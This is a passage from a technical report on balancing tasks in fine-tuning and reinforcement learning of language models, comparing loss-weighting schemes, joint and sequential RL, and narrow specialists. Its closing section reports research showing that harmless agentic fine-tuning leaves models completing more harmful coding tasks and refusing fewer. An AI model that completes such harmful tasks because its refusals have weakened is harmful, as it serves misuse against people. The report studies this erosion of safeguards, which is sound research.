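| FAMO | +0.9 | +1.7 | −2.9 | 1.0 |
| AutoScale | 0.0 | +5.7 | +0.4 | 1.2 to 1.5 |

On Cityscapes, pooling was harmful or slightly helpful depending on the fixed weights, which supports Xin and colleagues' view that the weights need tuning. Picking the best of 20 runs inflates the search results somewhat. The search is also slow, since one run on NuScenes took 156 hours and 20 consecutive runs would take more than four months. AutoScale came close to the searched weights in one run.

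A second version of AutoScale made the gradients equally long, which is also GradNorm's aim when α = 0. It ended 0.2% below the separate models on Cityscapes, while GradNorm ended 12.1% below them. The two methods have similar targets, which suggests that GradNorm's slow weight updates or its settings caused the gap.

All of this evidence on searches that use less compute comes from image tasks. For a language model with three tasks, sampling ratios act as loss weights, so the coarse sweep of mixtures described in the previous section is already a search over those weights.

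### Balanced losses for fine-tuning code models

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B-Python on five programming tasks. They trained a separate model for each task, one model on the pooled data without task weights, and one on the same pool with each task's average loss counted equally. By amount of packed text, comment writing made up about 42% of the pool, code completion 6% and writing code from a description 5%. Equal weighting gave each task a weight of 20%.

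The table gives percentages. For comments, it shows how often GPT-4 judged each model's answer the best of the three.

| Task | Separate models | Pooled, no task weights | Pooled, equal task weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python completion | 59.8 | 57.9 | 60.4 |
| Completion in four other languages | 44.2 | 49.5 | 50.8 |
| Code from a description | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.0 |
| Translation between languages | 63.3 | 73.3 | 74.2 |
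| Unit tests | 35.9 | 41.0 | 43.7 |
| Comments judged best | 28.0 | 31.4 | 38.8 |

Most of the improvement in translation and unit tests came from pooling, before any weighting. Equal task weights helped the two smallest datasets, but only by 4 of 164 problems in Python completion and 12 of 500 in writing code from a description. The score for comments improved even though that task's weight fell by more than half. The unit-test score is a loose measure because it counts a set of tests as correct if the given program passes them all, even if the tests check very little.

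MFTCoder also includes a scheme that adjusts the weights by validation loss, borrowing FAMO's idea of favouring the task with the smallest proportional improvement. The results in the table do not use this scheme. When Liu and colleagues tried FAMO, training time roughly doubled, the model needed more epochs, and the benefit did not justify the extra training.

*CoBa* (Gong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a scheme that needs less computation, partly in response to this problem. At each step, CoBa measures the loss on one small batch of validation data and divides each task's loss by its starting value. It then fits a straight line to each task's recent values. Its slope sᵢ is negative while the task is improving. CoBa turns the slopes into weights using two scores, each computed with the softmax function, which converts any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1.

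The relative score compares the K tasks with one another:

relative score = softmax of K · sᵢ / (|s₁| + … + |s_K|)

With slopes of −3, −2 and −1, the shares are 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51, so the task that is improving most slowly gets the most weight. This becomes a problem once a task starts to overfit. If the third slope changes to +1, that task's share rises to 0.74, although more training on it would probably do further harm.

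The absolute score corrects this by comparing each task's slope with its own recent history:

absolute score = softmax of −sᵢ / (average size of task i's recent slopes)

If the first two tasks keep improving steadily and the third has moved from −1 to +1, the shares become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. CoBa relies on the relative score while all tasks are improving and shifts towards the absolute score when any task stops improving or gets worse.

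The extra validation batch added 26% to the time per epoch on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 22% on one with 13 billion. Ordinary FAMO added 8% and 2%. A version of FAMO that used validation loss added about 80%, which probably explains the doubling that Liu and colleagues saw.

Gong and colleagues compared the methods on code completion in five programming languages, then on the five tasks Liu and colleagues used. Scores are percentages of problems solved, except for comments, which are scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference text.

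| Test and starting model | Separate | Equal weights | GradNorm | FAMO | CoBa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five languages, Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 27.4 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 27.8 | 29.4 |
| Five languages, CodeLlama-13B-Python | 49.0 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 52.9 |
| Five tasks, Phi-1.5: completion | 28.5 | 32.4 | 33.1 | 32.1 | 35.1 |
| Unit tests | 9.1 | 15.9 | 15.2 | 14.0 | 17.7 |
| Translation | 49.4 | 54.3 | 54.5 | 55.3 | 56.7 |
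| Code from a description | 41.0 | 41.4 | 41.0 | 40.2 | 41.0 |
| Comments (BLEU) | 34.6 | 34.5 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 35.4 |

CoBa led in six of the seven rows. Its leads over equal weights on the five languages were 15 and 28 problems out of 820. If each score comes from one run, these leads are about 0.8 and 1.4 standard errors, so neither is convincing alone. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence, though the rows share training runs and test problems. Of the five tasks, completion, unit tests and translation gained more from pooling with equal weights than from then switching to CoBa.

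GradNorm had little chance to help in this experiment because it updated the loss weights at the same very small learning rate as the model, and they stayed almost equal throughout.

Neither study compared its method with tuned fixed weights, the baseline that matched the specialised methods in Xin and colleagues' experiments. A few runs with different mixture ratios might therefore have produced the same gain over equal weights as CoBa. Both starting models date from 2023, and stronger ones may respond differently.

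### When to change the weights and when to change the data

Four measurements for each task help the team decide between the two: training loss, validation loss, the score on held-out tasks, and the length of the gradient. The team can divide each loss by its starting value to put the tasks on one chart. It should compare each task's final loss only with that of the matching specialist, because noisy tasks have higher losses than predictable ones.

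| What the curves show | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss is still falling after the other tasks have levelled off | The task learns slowly or has too little influence | Raise its weight or share |
| Validation loss rises while training loss falls | Overfitting | Lower its weight and collect new examples |
| Both losses are flat, well above the specialist's | Too little weight, or a conflict with another task | Double its weight in a short run |
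| Both losses stay flat after the weight goes up | Wrong answers or inconsistent formats | Inspect and correct the data |
| Validation loss falls but the task score does not | Validation examples that don't resemble the real task | Replace the validation or training examples |

Sampling a task's examples more often is usually a better way to increase its influence than multiplying its loss, because the gradients are less noisy. If a task overfits partway through a run, the team can resume from the last good checkpoint and reduce that task's share by hand. This imitates the most useful part of CoBa without adding code to the training loop.

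Score curves are necessary because loss can be a poor guide to whether generated code works. Gong and colleagues note that in their programming tests, the share of problems solved was only weakly related to the loss. A weighting scheme driven by validation loss can therefore equalise losses across tasks while leaving their scores uneven.

Gradient lengths are more informative than counts of conflicts. Yang and colleagues compared 19 sets of fixed weights on Cityscapes and found that under the better sets, the tasks had gradients of similar length and progressed more evenly. The angle between gradients did not distinguish good weights from bad ones. Royer and colleagues saw conflicts become more frequent late in training while the loss kept falling. Measuring the lengths once every few hundred steps takes little compute, and a task whose gradient is consistently ten times shorter than the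 others' is an obvious candidate for more weight.

Liu and colleagues found no benefit from weighting tasks separately when they had split them by difficulty or by programming language, and they recommend a split only where the tasks call for distinct abilities. Repair, browsing and function calling meet that condition. If several weightings of these three tasks improve one only by making another worse, the remaining options are a larger shared model or a specialist for the task that loses the most performance. A larger shared model improved both languages in Xin and colleagues' translation tests.

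## Reinforcement learning on several domains at once

In joint RL, a domain's influence on the model depends on the mixture ratio, the loss weights and how much the model can learn from its own training attempts in that domain. This last factor differs between domains and changes during training.

### What a joint run has to balance

Suppose the team with three jobs puts 40 repairs, 40 function calls and 40 browsing tasks in each batch, and the model makes several attempts at every prompt. GRPO gets no signal from a prompt whose attempts all earn the same reward. If the model always fails 70% of the repairs, always solves 60% of the function calls and earns the same reward on every attempt at 20% of the browsing tasks, then 12 repairs, 16 calls and 32 browsing tasks still provide a signal. Browsing supplies 53% of these prompts and repair 20%, although the team chose equal shares.

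*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of prompts that gave no training signal varied widely between tasks. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these prompts and draws replacements. In joint RL this does not restore the intended mix of tasks, because replacements from tasks with fewer no-signal prompts are more likely to pass the filter.

Differences in reward scale are a smaller problem. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes them but also magnifies small differences within a group. Two browsing attempts that a rubric scores at 0.50 and 0.52 get the same advantages as two repairs that score 0 and 1, so noise in a graded reward can move the weights as much as a real success. Dr. GRPO, another variant, omits the division, but then a domain scored from 0 to 10 has advantages ten times as large as one scored from 0 to 1. *GoLongRL* (2026), a paper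 on training models on long documents, describes the remaining difficulty as making different rewards produce gradients of similar size without losing information about which prompts are hard.

Rewards can also interfere with each other within one task. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that GRPO adds up a task's rewards before normalising, so rewards with larger scales can suppress the signal from those with smaller scales.

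As in SFT, long attempts count for more than short ones if the software averages the loss over tokens. They also take longer to generate, and some attempts take much longer to check than others. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Nemotron-Cascade* that checking a mathematical answer with a rule is orders of magnitude faster than running and testing a program, so a joint batch may have to wait for its slowest domain. In *To Mix or To Merge*, a step of 2,048 attempts took 16.0 GPU-hours in coding and 2.9 in science.

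### Gradients of very different sizes

Even when every domain supplies useful prompts, one domain's gradients can be much larger than another's. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, using three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and sampling every task equally often. They tested two sets of tasks. The first combined contest programming, competition mathematics (the MATH dataset), financial questions about tables, and Countdown, in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. The second combined three mathematics datasets, ranging from basic arithmetic to hard contest problems.

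Random noise makes a batch's gradient look longer than it is. Wu and colleagues therefore split each batch in half and multiplied the two halves' gradients together:

estimated squared length = g₁ · g₂

The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average. On Qwen2.5-7B, the squared gradient norm for programming was up to 15 times as large as for MATH. In the mathematics set, the squared gradient norm for arithmetic was up to 33 times as large as for the other tasks, so the gradient was up to about 5.7 times as long.

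A larger gradient would be harmless if it meant that the task had more to gain. To test whether it does, Wu and colleagues compared each task's average reward shortly before and after several points in training. Programming had the largest gradients but one of the smallest gains. Among the three mathematics tasks, arithmetic improved least in the second half of training but still had the largest gradients.

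They offer a partial explanation from optimisation theory. If a task's loss meets certain conditions on its curvature, then

2μ ≤ (squared gradient length) / (amount by which the loss can still fall) ≤ 2β

where μ and β are constants that depend on the task. Within one task, a larger gradient suggests that there is more left to learn. Two tasks can have very different constants, so comparing their gradients may reveal nothing about which has more to gain. Rewards, advantages and response lengths did not explain the differences between tasks either. The same average advantage came with much smaller gradients on MATH than on the financial questions.

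Wu and colleagues sampled tasks with large gradients more often to test whether those tasks deserved more training. Average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, by up to 3.7 points, and rose by 0.9 points in the sixth. Gradient length is therefore a poor guide to how much training each task should get, but the experiment did not test whether correcting the imbalance by equalising the gradients would help.

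### Corrections by task

Ramesh and colleagues correct the sampling by setting a target number of useful prompts for each task and drawing until they reach it or hit a limit. If a share ρ of a task's prompts gives no signal, they draw from that task 1/(1 − ρ) times as often, up to a cap. In the example above, getting 40 useful prompts from each task would take about 133 repair prompts, 100 function-calling prompts and 50 browsing prompts. That is 2.4 times the original number, and nearly half would be repairs, which are probably the most expensive to run.

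The method also adjusts the task weights during training. Schemes driven by the training loss, such as FAMO, do not transfer directly, because the GRPO loss can be zero both for a task the model always solves and for one it never solves. Ramesh and colleagues instead give task k the score

Iₖ + λJₖ

where Jₖ is its average reward and Iₖ is the latest improvement in its GRPO objective. Tasks with below-average scores gain weight. A large λ favours the weakest task, and a small one favours the task that is improving most slowly. When they used the reward alone, almost all the weight went to whichever task was worst at the time, and the others got very little training.

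On nine puzzle tasks with Qwen2.5-3B, the method raised accuracy on the weakest task by 16 points over ordinary GRPO and 6 points over DAPO. Those gains came at a high λ, and average accuracy fell as λ rose. On a 7B model with a mixture of mathematics, science and abstract puzzles, the method took 5.5 hours to match DAPO's final accuracy of 25% on the weakest task, which DAPO took 13.3 hours to reach. None of these tasks involved an agent.

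*PAC* (2026) favours tasks whose recent advantages have been large, on the theory that the model can still learn from tasks whose rewards vary. Its supporting argument assumes that equal advantages produce similar gradients in different tasks, but they did not in Wu and colleagues' measurements.

In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on equal amounts of mathematics and chat, using PCGrad to remove the conflicting parts of the gradients. One version applied PCGrad to the whole gradient, and another applied it separately to each module, such as one layer's attention block. The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks.

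| Joint RL method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40.4 | 25.9 |
| Advantages normalised within each task | 41.9 | – |
| PCGrad on the whole gradient | 44.2 | 30.1 |
| PCGrad on each module | 44.9 | 30.2 |

Ordinary PCGrad produced most of the gain. On Qwen, about two-thirds of the module version's lead over the uncorrected run came from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. The uncorrected run is also a weaker baseline than the tuned fixed weights that matched PCGrad in Xin and colleagues' translation experiments. But changing the mixture ratio was not enough by itself, since the joint model still scored below the mathematics specialist in mathematics when the mixture was 90% mathematics.

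In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics, code, question answering and creative writing. They tested CGPO, another gradient-level method, which computes a separate update for each domain. It averaged 65.3, no better than the 65.6 from plain joint RL with equal shares from each domain. A team can reasonably start with equal shares of useful prompts and add a correction only if the model scores below its specialist in one domain.

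### Joint RL against consolidated specialists

*To Mix or To Merge* compares joint RL with separate specialists and with eight ways of combining those specialists. Every model starts from the same checkpoint, Qwen3-4B-Base after SFT on 14 million open examples. The five domains are mathematics, contest programming, science, instruction following and agent work (workplace tasks that require tools). Each specialist trained for 400 steps of GRPO. The joint model trained for 1,000 steps on a mix of the five datasets, without any of the corrections described above.

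The distilled model in the table learned from all five specialists by on-policy distillation. GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam contain difficult science and academic questions, and IFBench tests instruction following.

| Benchmark | After SFT | Specialist in that domain | Distilled | Joint RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.0 | 77.7 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.3 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
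| LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.3 | 63.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 52.0 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.8 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.7 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
| IFEval | 79.5 | 90.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| IFBench | 38.4 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| BFCL v3 | 50.1 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 60.7 |
| Average | 48.0 | 60.2 | 61.6 | 61.2 |

The joint model beat the relevant specialist on six of the nine benchmarks and lost about two points on each of the two coding benchmarks. Its average was 0.4 points below the distilled model's, a gap too small to show that either route is better. The distilled model was the best of eight consolidated models on the same benchmarks, so its score is probably somewhat inflated.

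Simply averaging the specialists' weights scored 53.7. The other six methods scored between 60.2 and 61.0. The best of these, TIES, discards small weight changes and resolves conflicts in the direction of the rest before combining them. It needs no further training. Distillation scored about 0.6 points higher than TIES but took an extra 1,452 GPU-hours.

Training the five specialists took 15,779 GPU-hours, or 17,230 with distillation. Joint RL took 10,051, which is 58.3% of the total with distillation. The saving comes entirely from running 1,000 steps instead of 2,000, since each joint step took 10.1 GPU-hours on average, compared with 7.9 for a specialist step.

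A second comparison matched the number of steps. Five specialists, trained for 200 steps each and then merged, averaged 57.0, which was 4.15 points below joint RL. Some of that gap may come from joint RL's extra compute. If a specialist's compute grows in proportion to its steps, the five short runs took about 7,900 GPU-hours, and joint RL used about 27% more.

### Transfer to tool use and losses elsewhere

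RL on mathematics, coding, science or instruction following barely changed tool use. The model scored 50.1 on BFCL after SFT, and the four resulting specialists scored between 49.6 and 50.6. Their training attempts contained no tool calls or multi-turn interaction.

The other domains helped once tool-use data was present. The agent specialist trained on 51,200 prompts (counting repeats) and scored 59.1 on BFCL. If the joint run sampled in proportion to dataset size, it drew only about 14,900 agent prompts, yet it scored 60.7. Merging the agent specialist with the coding specialist gave 62.3 and with the mathematics specialist 61.5, but merging it with the science specialist lowered the score slightly, to 58.8. Each score comes from one run, so differences of a point or two are uncertain, but the pattern suggests that reasoning skills help an agent only after it has learned to use its tools.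 The coding data consisted of contest problems, so these results don't rule out that training on software repair would improve function calling.

*To Mix or To Merge* proposes that a specialist merges well when the probabilities it assigns to text are similar to the merged model's. On mathematics prompts, the coding specialist's probabilities were close to the merged model's, and merging it with the mathematics specialist raised the AIME 2024 score from 77.7 to 80.3. The science specialist's probabilities were not close, and merging it lowered the score to 75.1. The cut-off for "close" was a rough choice, so the rule needs testing on other models.

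An average score can hide losses on individual problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, each attempted 64 times, the joint model did better than the mathematics specialist on 12, worse on 9 and the same on 9. These counts come from the paper's table, and its text gives different ones. Most of the joint model's gains came from four problems, and without them the specialist would have been ahead.

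Joint RL also did badly on a test of process checking, in which each model judged its own attempts from the reasoning alone. The SFT model averaged 83.3, the agent specialist 91.1 and the joint model 58.1. The distilled model scored 81.0 and a weight-merged model 82.3, so both largely avoided the loss. *To Mix or To Merge* attributes the drop to interference between domains, but the joint model also trained for 2.5 times as many steps as any specialist, which could be the cause.

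The largest fall was on IFEval, from 72.3 to 27.5. The joint model solved 93.5% of those tasks, so if the score is the share of correct verdicts, approving every attempt would have scored about 93. In that case, it must have rejected many of its own good answers or given no readable verdict, which the scoring counted as a rejection. A team that wants a model to check its own work should test for both failures directly.

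### Training on one domain after another

Sequential RL, also called cascade RL, is a third option. The team trains the model on one domain, picks the best checkpoint, then continues from it on the next. Each stage can have its own reward, length limit and learning rate, which avoids most of the balancing problems of a mixed batch. But the stages cannot run in parallel, and a later stage can undo the gains from an earlier one.

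Wang and colleagues trained 8B and 14B models in stages, starting with human preferences and instruction following, then moving on to mathematics, contest programming and software repair. They report that later stages rarely lowered scores on earlier domains and sometimes raised them.

Ding and colleagues found clear forgetting in their four domains. The table shows the scores after each stage and after a short final return to training on mathematics.

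| Domain | Start | After code | After mathematics | After question answering | After writing | After the return to mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.2 | 59.6 | 66.5 | 59.9 | 57.7 | 66.0 |
| Code | 29.6 | 52.7 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 51.1 |
| Question answering | 60.6 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| Writing | 82.4 | 82.4 | 81.4 | 81.8 | 86.5 | 86.0 |

On a graph, forgetting appears when a domain's score rises during its own stage and falls after the switch. A team sees this only if it keeps testing every domain through every stage. Mathematics lost almost nine points, while code lost about two. The short return to mathematics recovered nearly all of its loss and brought the average to 66.4, slightly above the 65.6 from plain joint RL. Each result comes from a single training run, so the recovery in mathematics is better evidence than the small lead in the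 average.

During joint training, the gradients for mathematics and question answering were almost at right angles, so their product was close to zero and predicted little interference. That product is only a first approximation. If later training changes the weights by δ, a fuller one for the change in the mathematics loss is

h · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where h is the gradient of the mathematics loss and H describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. After training on mathematics, h may be small, but a change can still do damage in a direction where the loss curves steeply. Ding and colleagues reversed the question-answering changes in selected parts of the network, about a tenth of it. This recovered 57% of the mathematics accuracy lost in that stage and cost only 0.13 points in question answering.

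Cai and colleagues describe a second problem, rigidity, in which a model trained on one domain may learn the next less well than a fresh specialist does. Qwen trained on mathematics and then on chat scored 9.6 points below the chat specialist on chat. Mathematics training had made its outputs less varied, leaving it fewer alternatives to explore. On a graph, rigidity appears as a low plateau in the new domain's score while the model is still training on that domain, before any forgetting could occur.

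The best order differed between models. Training on chat first gave the better average on Qwen (42.0 against 39.7), but on Llama it removed almost all of the chat ability, and training on mathematics first was better (27.9 against 21.5). On both models, the better order scored higher than uncorrected joint RL and the worse order scored lower. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also reports that the best order depends on the model, and it trains non-conflicting domains together in one stage.

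Later training stages can strengthen an earlier skill. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a model whose first training stage was calendar scheduling scored 0.74 on that task after its final stage, compared with 0.54 for the scheduling specialist.

In other direct comparisons, joint RL scored higher than sequential training. On the weakest of the nine puzzle tasks, Ramesh and colleagues' joint method reached 46.3%, against 41.1% for the best sequential run. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, joint RL had a normalised score of 0.88, against 0.78 for the sequential model.

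### From a 4B model to larger systems

*To Mix or To Merge* uses a small model and open datasets, which makes it practical to train every alternative from one checkpoint and allows other researchers to repeat the work. It shows that five domains can share an RL run without much harm to average scores. It does not establish how often that happens, because it tested one base model and reports no repeated training runs. The starting model had also been trained on examples from most of these domains during SFT, which may have made them easier to combine.

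The 58.3% figure is unlikely to carry over to other systems because it depends on the chosen number of steps and on tasks with a limit of 32,000 tokens per attempt. Software repairs that run for 50 rounds in a sandbox would change the resources each step uses and could leave much of the hardware idle. Interference may also change with model size, as it did in Standley and colleagues' vision networks.

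Results from other models are less favourable to joint RL. T-Tech found strong interference between domains, and *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) reports that joint RL on a 9B model scored below distilled specialists on image and video tasks. Joint RL can work in large systems, as it did for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, but their developers did not publish a detailed comparison with separate specialists. A team can test its own domains by doing a short joint run on the model it plans to use, then comparing each domain's curve with its specialist's after the same number of prompts from that domain.

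## Training a specialist and what narrow training costs

A specialist is most worth training when one job matters far more than the rest and the team can produce plenty of data for it. For example, if the job is repairing a single company's code, a model trained on that code can learn its functions and conventions in advance, whereas a general model has to find them again in every session.

### A coding agent for one repository

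In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to work on one repository (a project's stored code) at a time. Its training examples came from a larger open model, GLM-4.5-Air, which acted as the teacher. The method needs neither bug reports nor tests:

1. Pick a random function from working code and tell the teacher that it has a bug of a certain type, drawn from a list of 51. Usually there is no such bug, so the teacher finds something else to improve, such as a missing check or unclear code.
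2. Have the teacher describe its change in the style of a request on GitHub.
3. Give the teacher only that description and the original code, and ask it to make the change again.
4. Calculate what share of the lines changed in the first attempt also appear in the second.

Each specialist trained on 5,000 first attempts and 3,000 second attempts in which at least half the lines matched. This threshold may not matter much, since in a separate test on general code, training on attempts with no matching lines worked about as well as training on perfect matches. Shen and colleagues suggest that even a wrong change can show how to search and edit a project.

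They tested the specialists on the SWE-bench Verified tasks from Django (a web framework) and SymPy (an algebra library). The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Django (231 tasks) | SymPy (75 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 8,000 runs from that repository | 52.2 | 51.1 |
| Trained on 4,000 runs from each | 50.1 | 46.2 |
| Trained on 10,000 general runs | 45.6 | 48.9 |
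| Teacher | 51.2 | 48.9 |

On Django, the specialist beat the model with general training by 6.6 points, or about 15 tasks. Training on general data did not match the teacher's performance even with 16,000 runs. On SymPy, the specialist led by fewer than two tasks. The model trained on both repositories had half as much data for each, and solved about five fewer Django tasks and four fewer SymPy tasks than the specialists.

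Shen and colleagues also tried mixtures with 25% and 75% Django data. Their fitted curves rise with the Django share. But at 1,500 runs, the published significance tests imply that the 75% mixture did at least as well as pure Django data, so a small share of other code may do little harm.

A specialist costs about $1,300. Tim Dettmers, one of the developers, writes in a blog post that generating 7,000 runs took 19 GPU-days.

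The match with the teacher is less certain than the gain over general data. Shen and colleagues rate the match as low-confidence, and the published scores use whichever of three data filters worked best on the same test tasks. Without a filter, the Django specialist scored 49.9%. Qwen3-32B's earlier training data also probably included these public repositories, so the benefit on private code could be larger or smaller.

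### Skills lost outside the task

Heavy specialisation can remove almost all of a skill the base model had. Goedel-Prover-V2 is Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, in which each proof is code that a program can check. Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, report that this fine-tuning cut accuracy on a part of BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, from 89.4% to 4.6%. The fine-tuned model almost never made a valid tool call, even when the prompt told it to.

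Training on software repair usually does less damage. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested seven public models that other groups had fine-tuned for SWE-bench. The tests used 359 pieces of Django code. Each model had to write a method from its description, complete a half-written method, or fix a broken one given the error trace, all in a single reply and without a harness. They also tested the models on contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The table shows each model's change from its starting point, in percentage points.

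| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Write a method | Complete a method | Fix a method | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
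| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Outside SWE-bench, scores fell in 18 of 28 comparisons. With one run on 359 tasks, a change must be at least about 7.3 points to be distinguishable from noise. Seven changes were that large, and all were losses. Four of these came from SWE-agent-LM-7B, which sometimes ignored the requested answer format.

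The smaller changes still form a pattern. The first four models all got better at writing methods and worse at fixing them, although they had been trained to repair software. They had learned to make repairs over many steps with tools, which did not help them fix a method in one reply. DeepSWE-Preview, the only model with more gains than losses, was trained with RL.

RL specialists also did fairly well outside their training environments in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026). Xi, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in one of five simple environments at a time and tested it in the other four. Scores rose in 15 of these 20 comparisons, and the average change was +3.4 points, compared with +41 in the training environments.

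Individual results differed widely from the average. Training on search questions raised the score in WebShop, a simulated shop, from 28.6 to 47.1, because the agent had learned to write better queries. Training in BabyAI, a grid world, instead lowered the WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and the agent had come to depend on that list, which WebShop does not provide.

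Two other RL experiments found little or no loss. In *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026), a coding model trained to write solvers for one kind of problem fell from 82.3% to 80.9% on HumanEval, a difference of about two test problems. In *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), training on search tasks raised a general-knowledge score from 93.0% to 94.7%.

An RL specialist can also lose skills within its own domain. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) saved 100 checkpoints of a search agent and found that the best one solved fewer tasks than all 100 had solved collectively. Luck probably explains part of that gap, because a model with a 5% chance of solving a task will almost certainly solve it at least once in 100 tries.

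### Dependence on one harness

Shen and colleagues trained SERA in SWE-agent, whose editing tool is called `str_replace_editor`. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, has separate tools for reading, editing and writing files, so they had to build a translator between the two. Even a difference in whitespace could get the model stuck in a loop, checking edits it had already made. With the translator, SERA still tries to submit its finished work through a tool that Claude Code doesn't have.

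Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, used SWE-bench Verified to measure this dependence. The table includes the two untrained models the specialists started from.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 23.2 | 8.0 | 18.4 | 29.0 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 44.2 | 37.6 | 8.4 | 52.6 |
| SERA-32B | 33.4 | 26.4 | 35.8 | 54.2 |
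| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.8 | 15.6 | 26.2 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, untrained | 26.8 | 14.0 | 27.6 | 25.2 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 46.0 | 20.4 | 35.8 | 49.7 |

The specialists' OpenHands scores come from their developers, though SERA's was measured in SWE-agent. SWE-Lego did badly in OpenCode because that harness could not parse its tool calls.

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the dependence, since the specialists' scores vary by more points than the untrained models'. The difference is less clear in percentage terms. SERA's score was 51% lower in its worst harness than in its best, while untrained Qwen3-32B's was 72% lower. In the other three harnesses, the specialists still beat their starting models in 11 of the 12 tests, though often by much less than their published scores suggest. The Nebius model led its starting model by 24.5 points in OpenHands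 and 6.4 in mini-swe-agent.

Training in the new harness recovers some of the loss. Thangarajah and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful Claude Code runs that each began with a written plan. Its score in Claude Code rose from 42.8% to 52.8%. The gains in OpenCode (46.0% to 47.6%) and mini-swe-agent (35.4% to 39.2%) were small enough to be noise.

Large general models seem to depend less on the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three of them on 642 tasks in three harnesses. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, but changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40.

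Varied training data may be one reason. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) links that model's steady results across harnesses to the many tool formats in its training data. But Nex-N1 also trained on several formats and still did badly in two of the four harnesses.

### When the work changes after training

A specialist can fall behind its teacher even in its own repository when test runs can be longer than those it trained on. Shen and colleagues' specialists trained on runs of up to 32,000 tokens. When the test limit rose to 64,000 tokens, the teacher gained about 7 points on each repository. The Django specialist gained 4.3 points and the SymPy specialist lost 3.1, which left them 2 and 8 points behind the teacher they had matched.

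Changing the software version did no such harm to Thangarajah and colleagues' fine-tuned model, which scored 52.8% in the version of Claude Code it had trained in and 54.6% in a later one.

The code also changes over time. Shen and colleagues generated their training runs from five versions of each repository, spread over the same years as the test tasks. A deployed specialist will work on code written after its training data, and their experiment does not measure how quickly its advantage fades.

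### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. In an early demonstration, training on mathematics and medical knowledge reduced refusals. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with ordinary agent data. The table gives the percentage of harmful coding tasks that five models completed and refused, before and after fine-tuning on harmless coding runs.

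| Model | Completed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

A model's completion rate can rise because the model has become more willing or more capable. On harmful web tasks, Qwen's completion rate rose from 14% to 57% even though its refusal rate also rose, from 3% to 13%, so better browsing skills must account for much of the increase. On the coding tasks, refusals fell in all five models, though only slightly in GPT-4o-mini. All of these models are now about two years old, and newer ones may respond differently.

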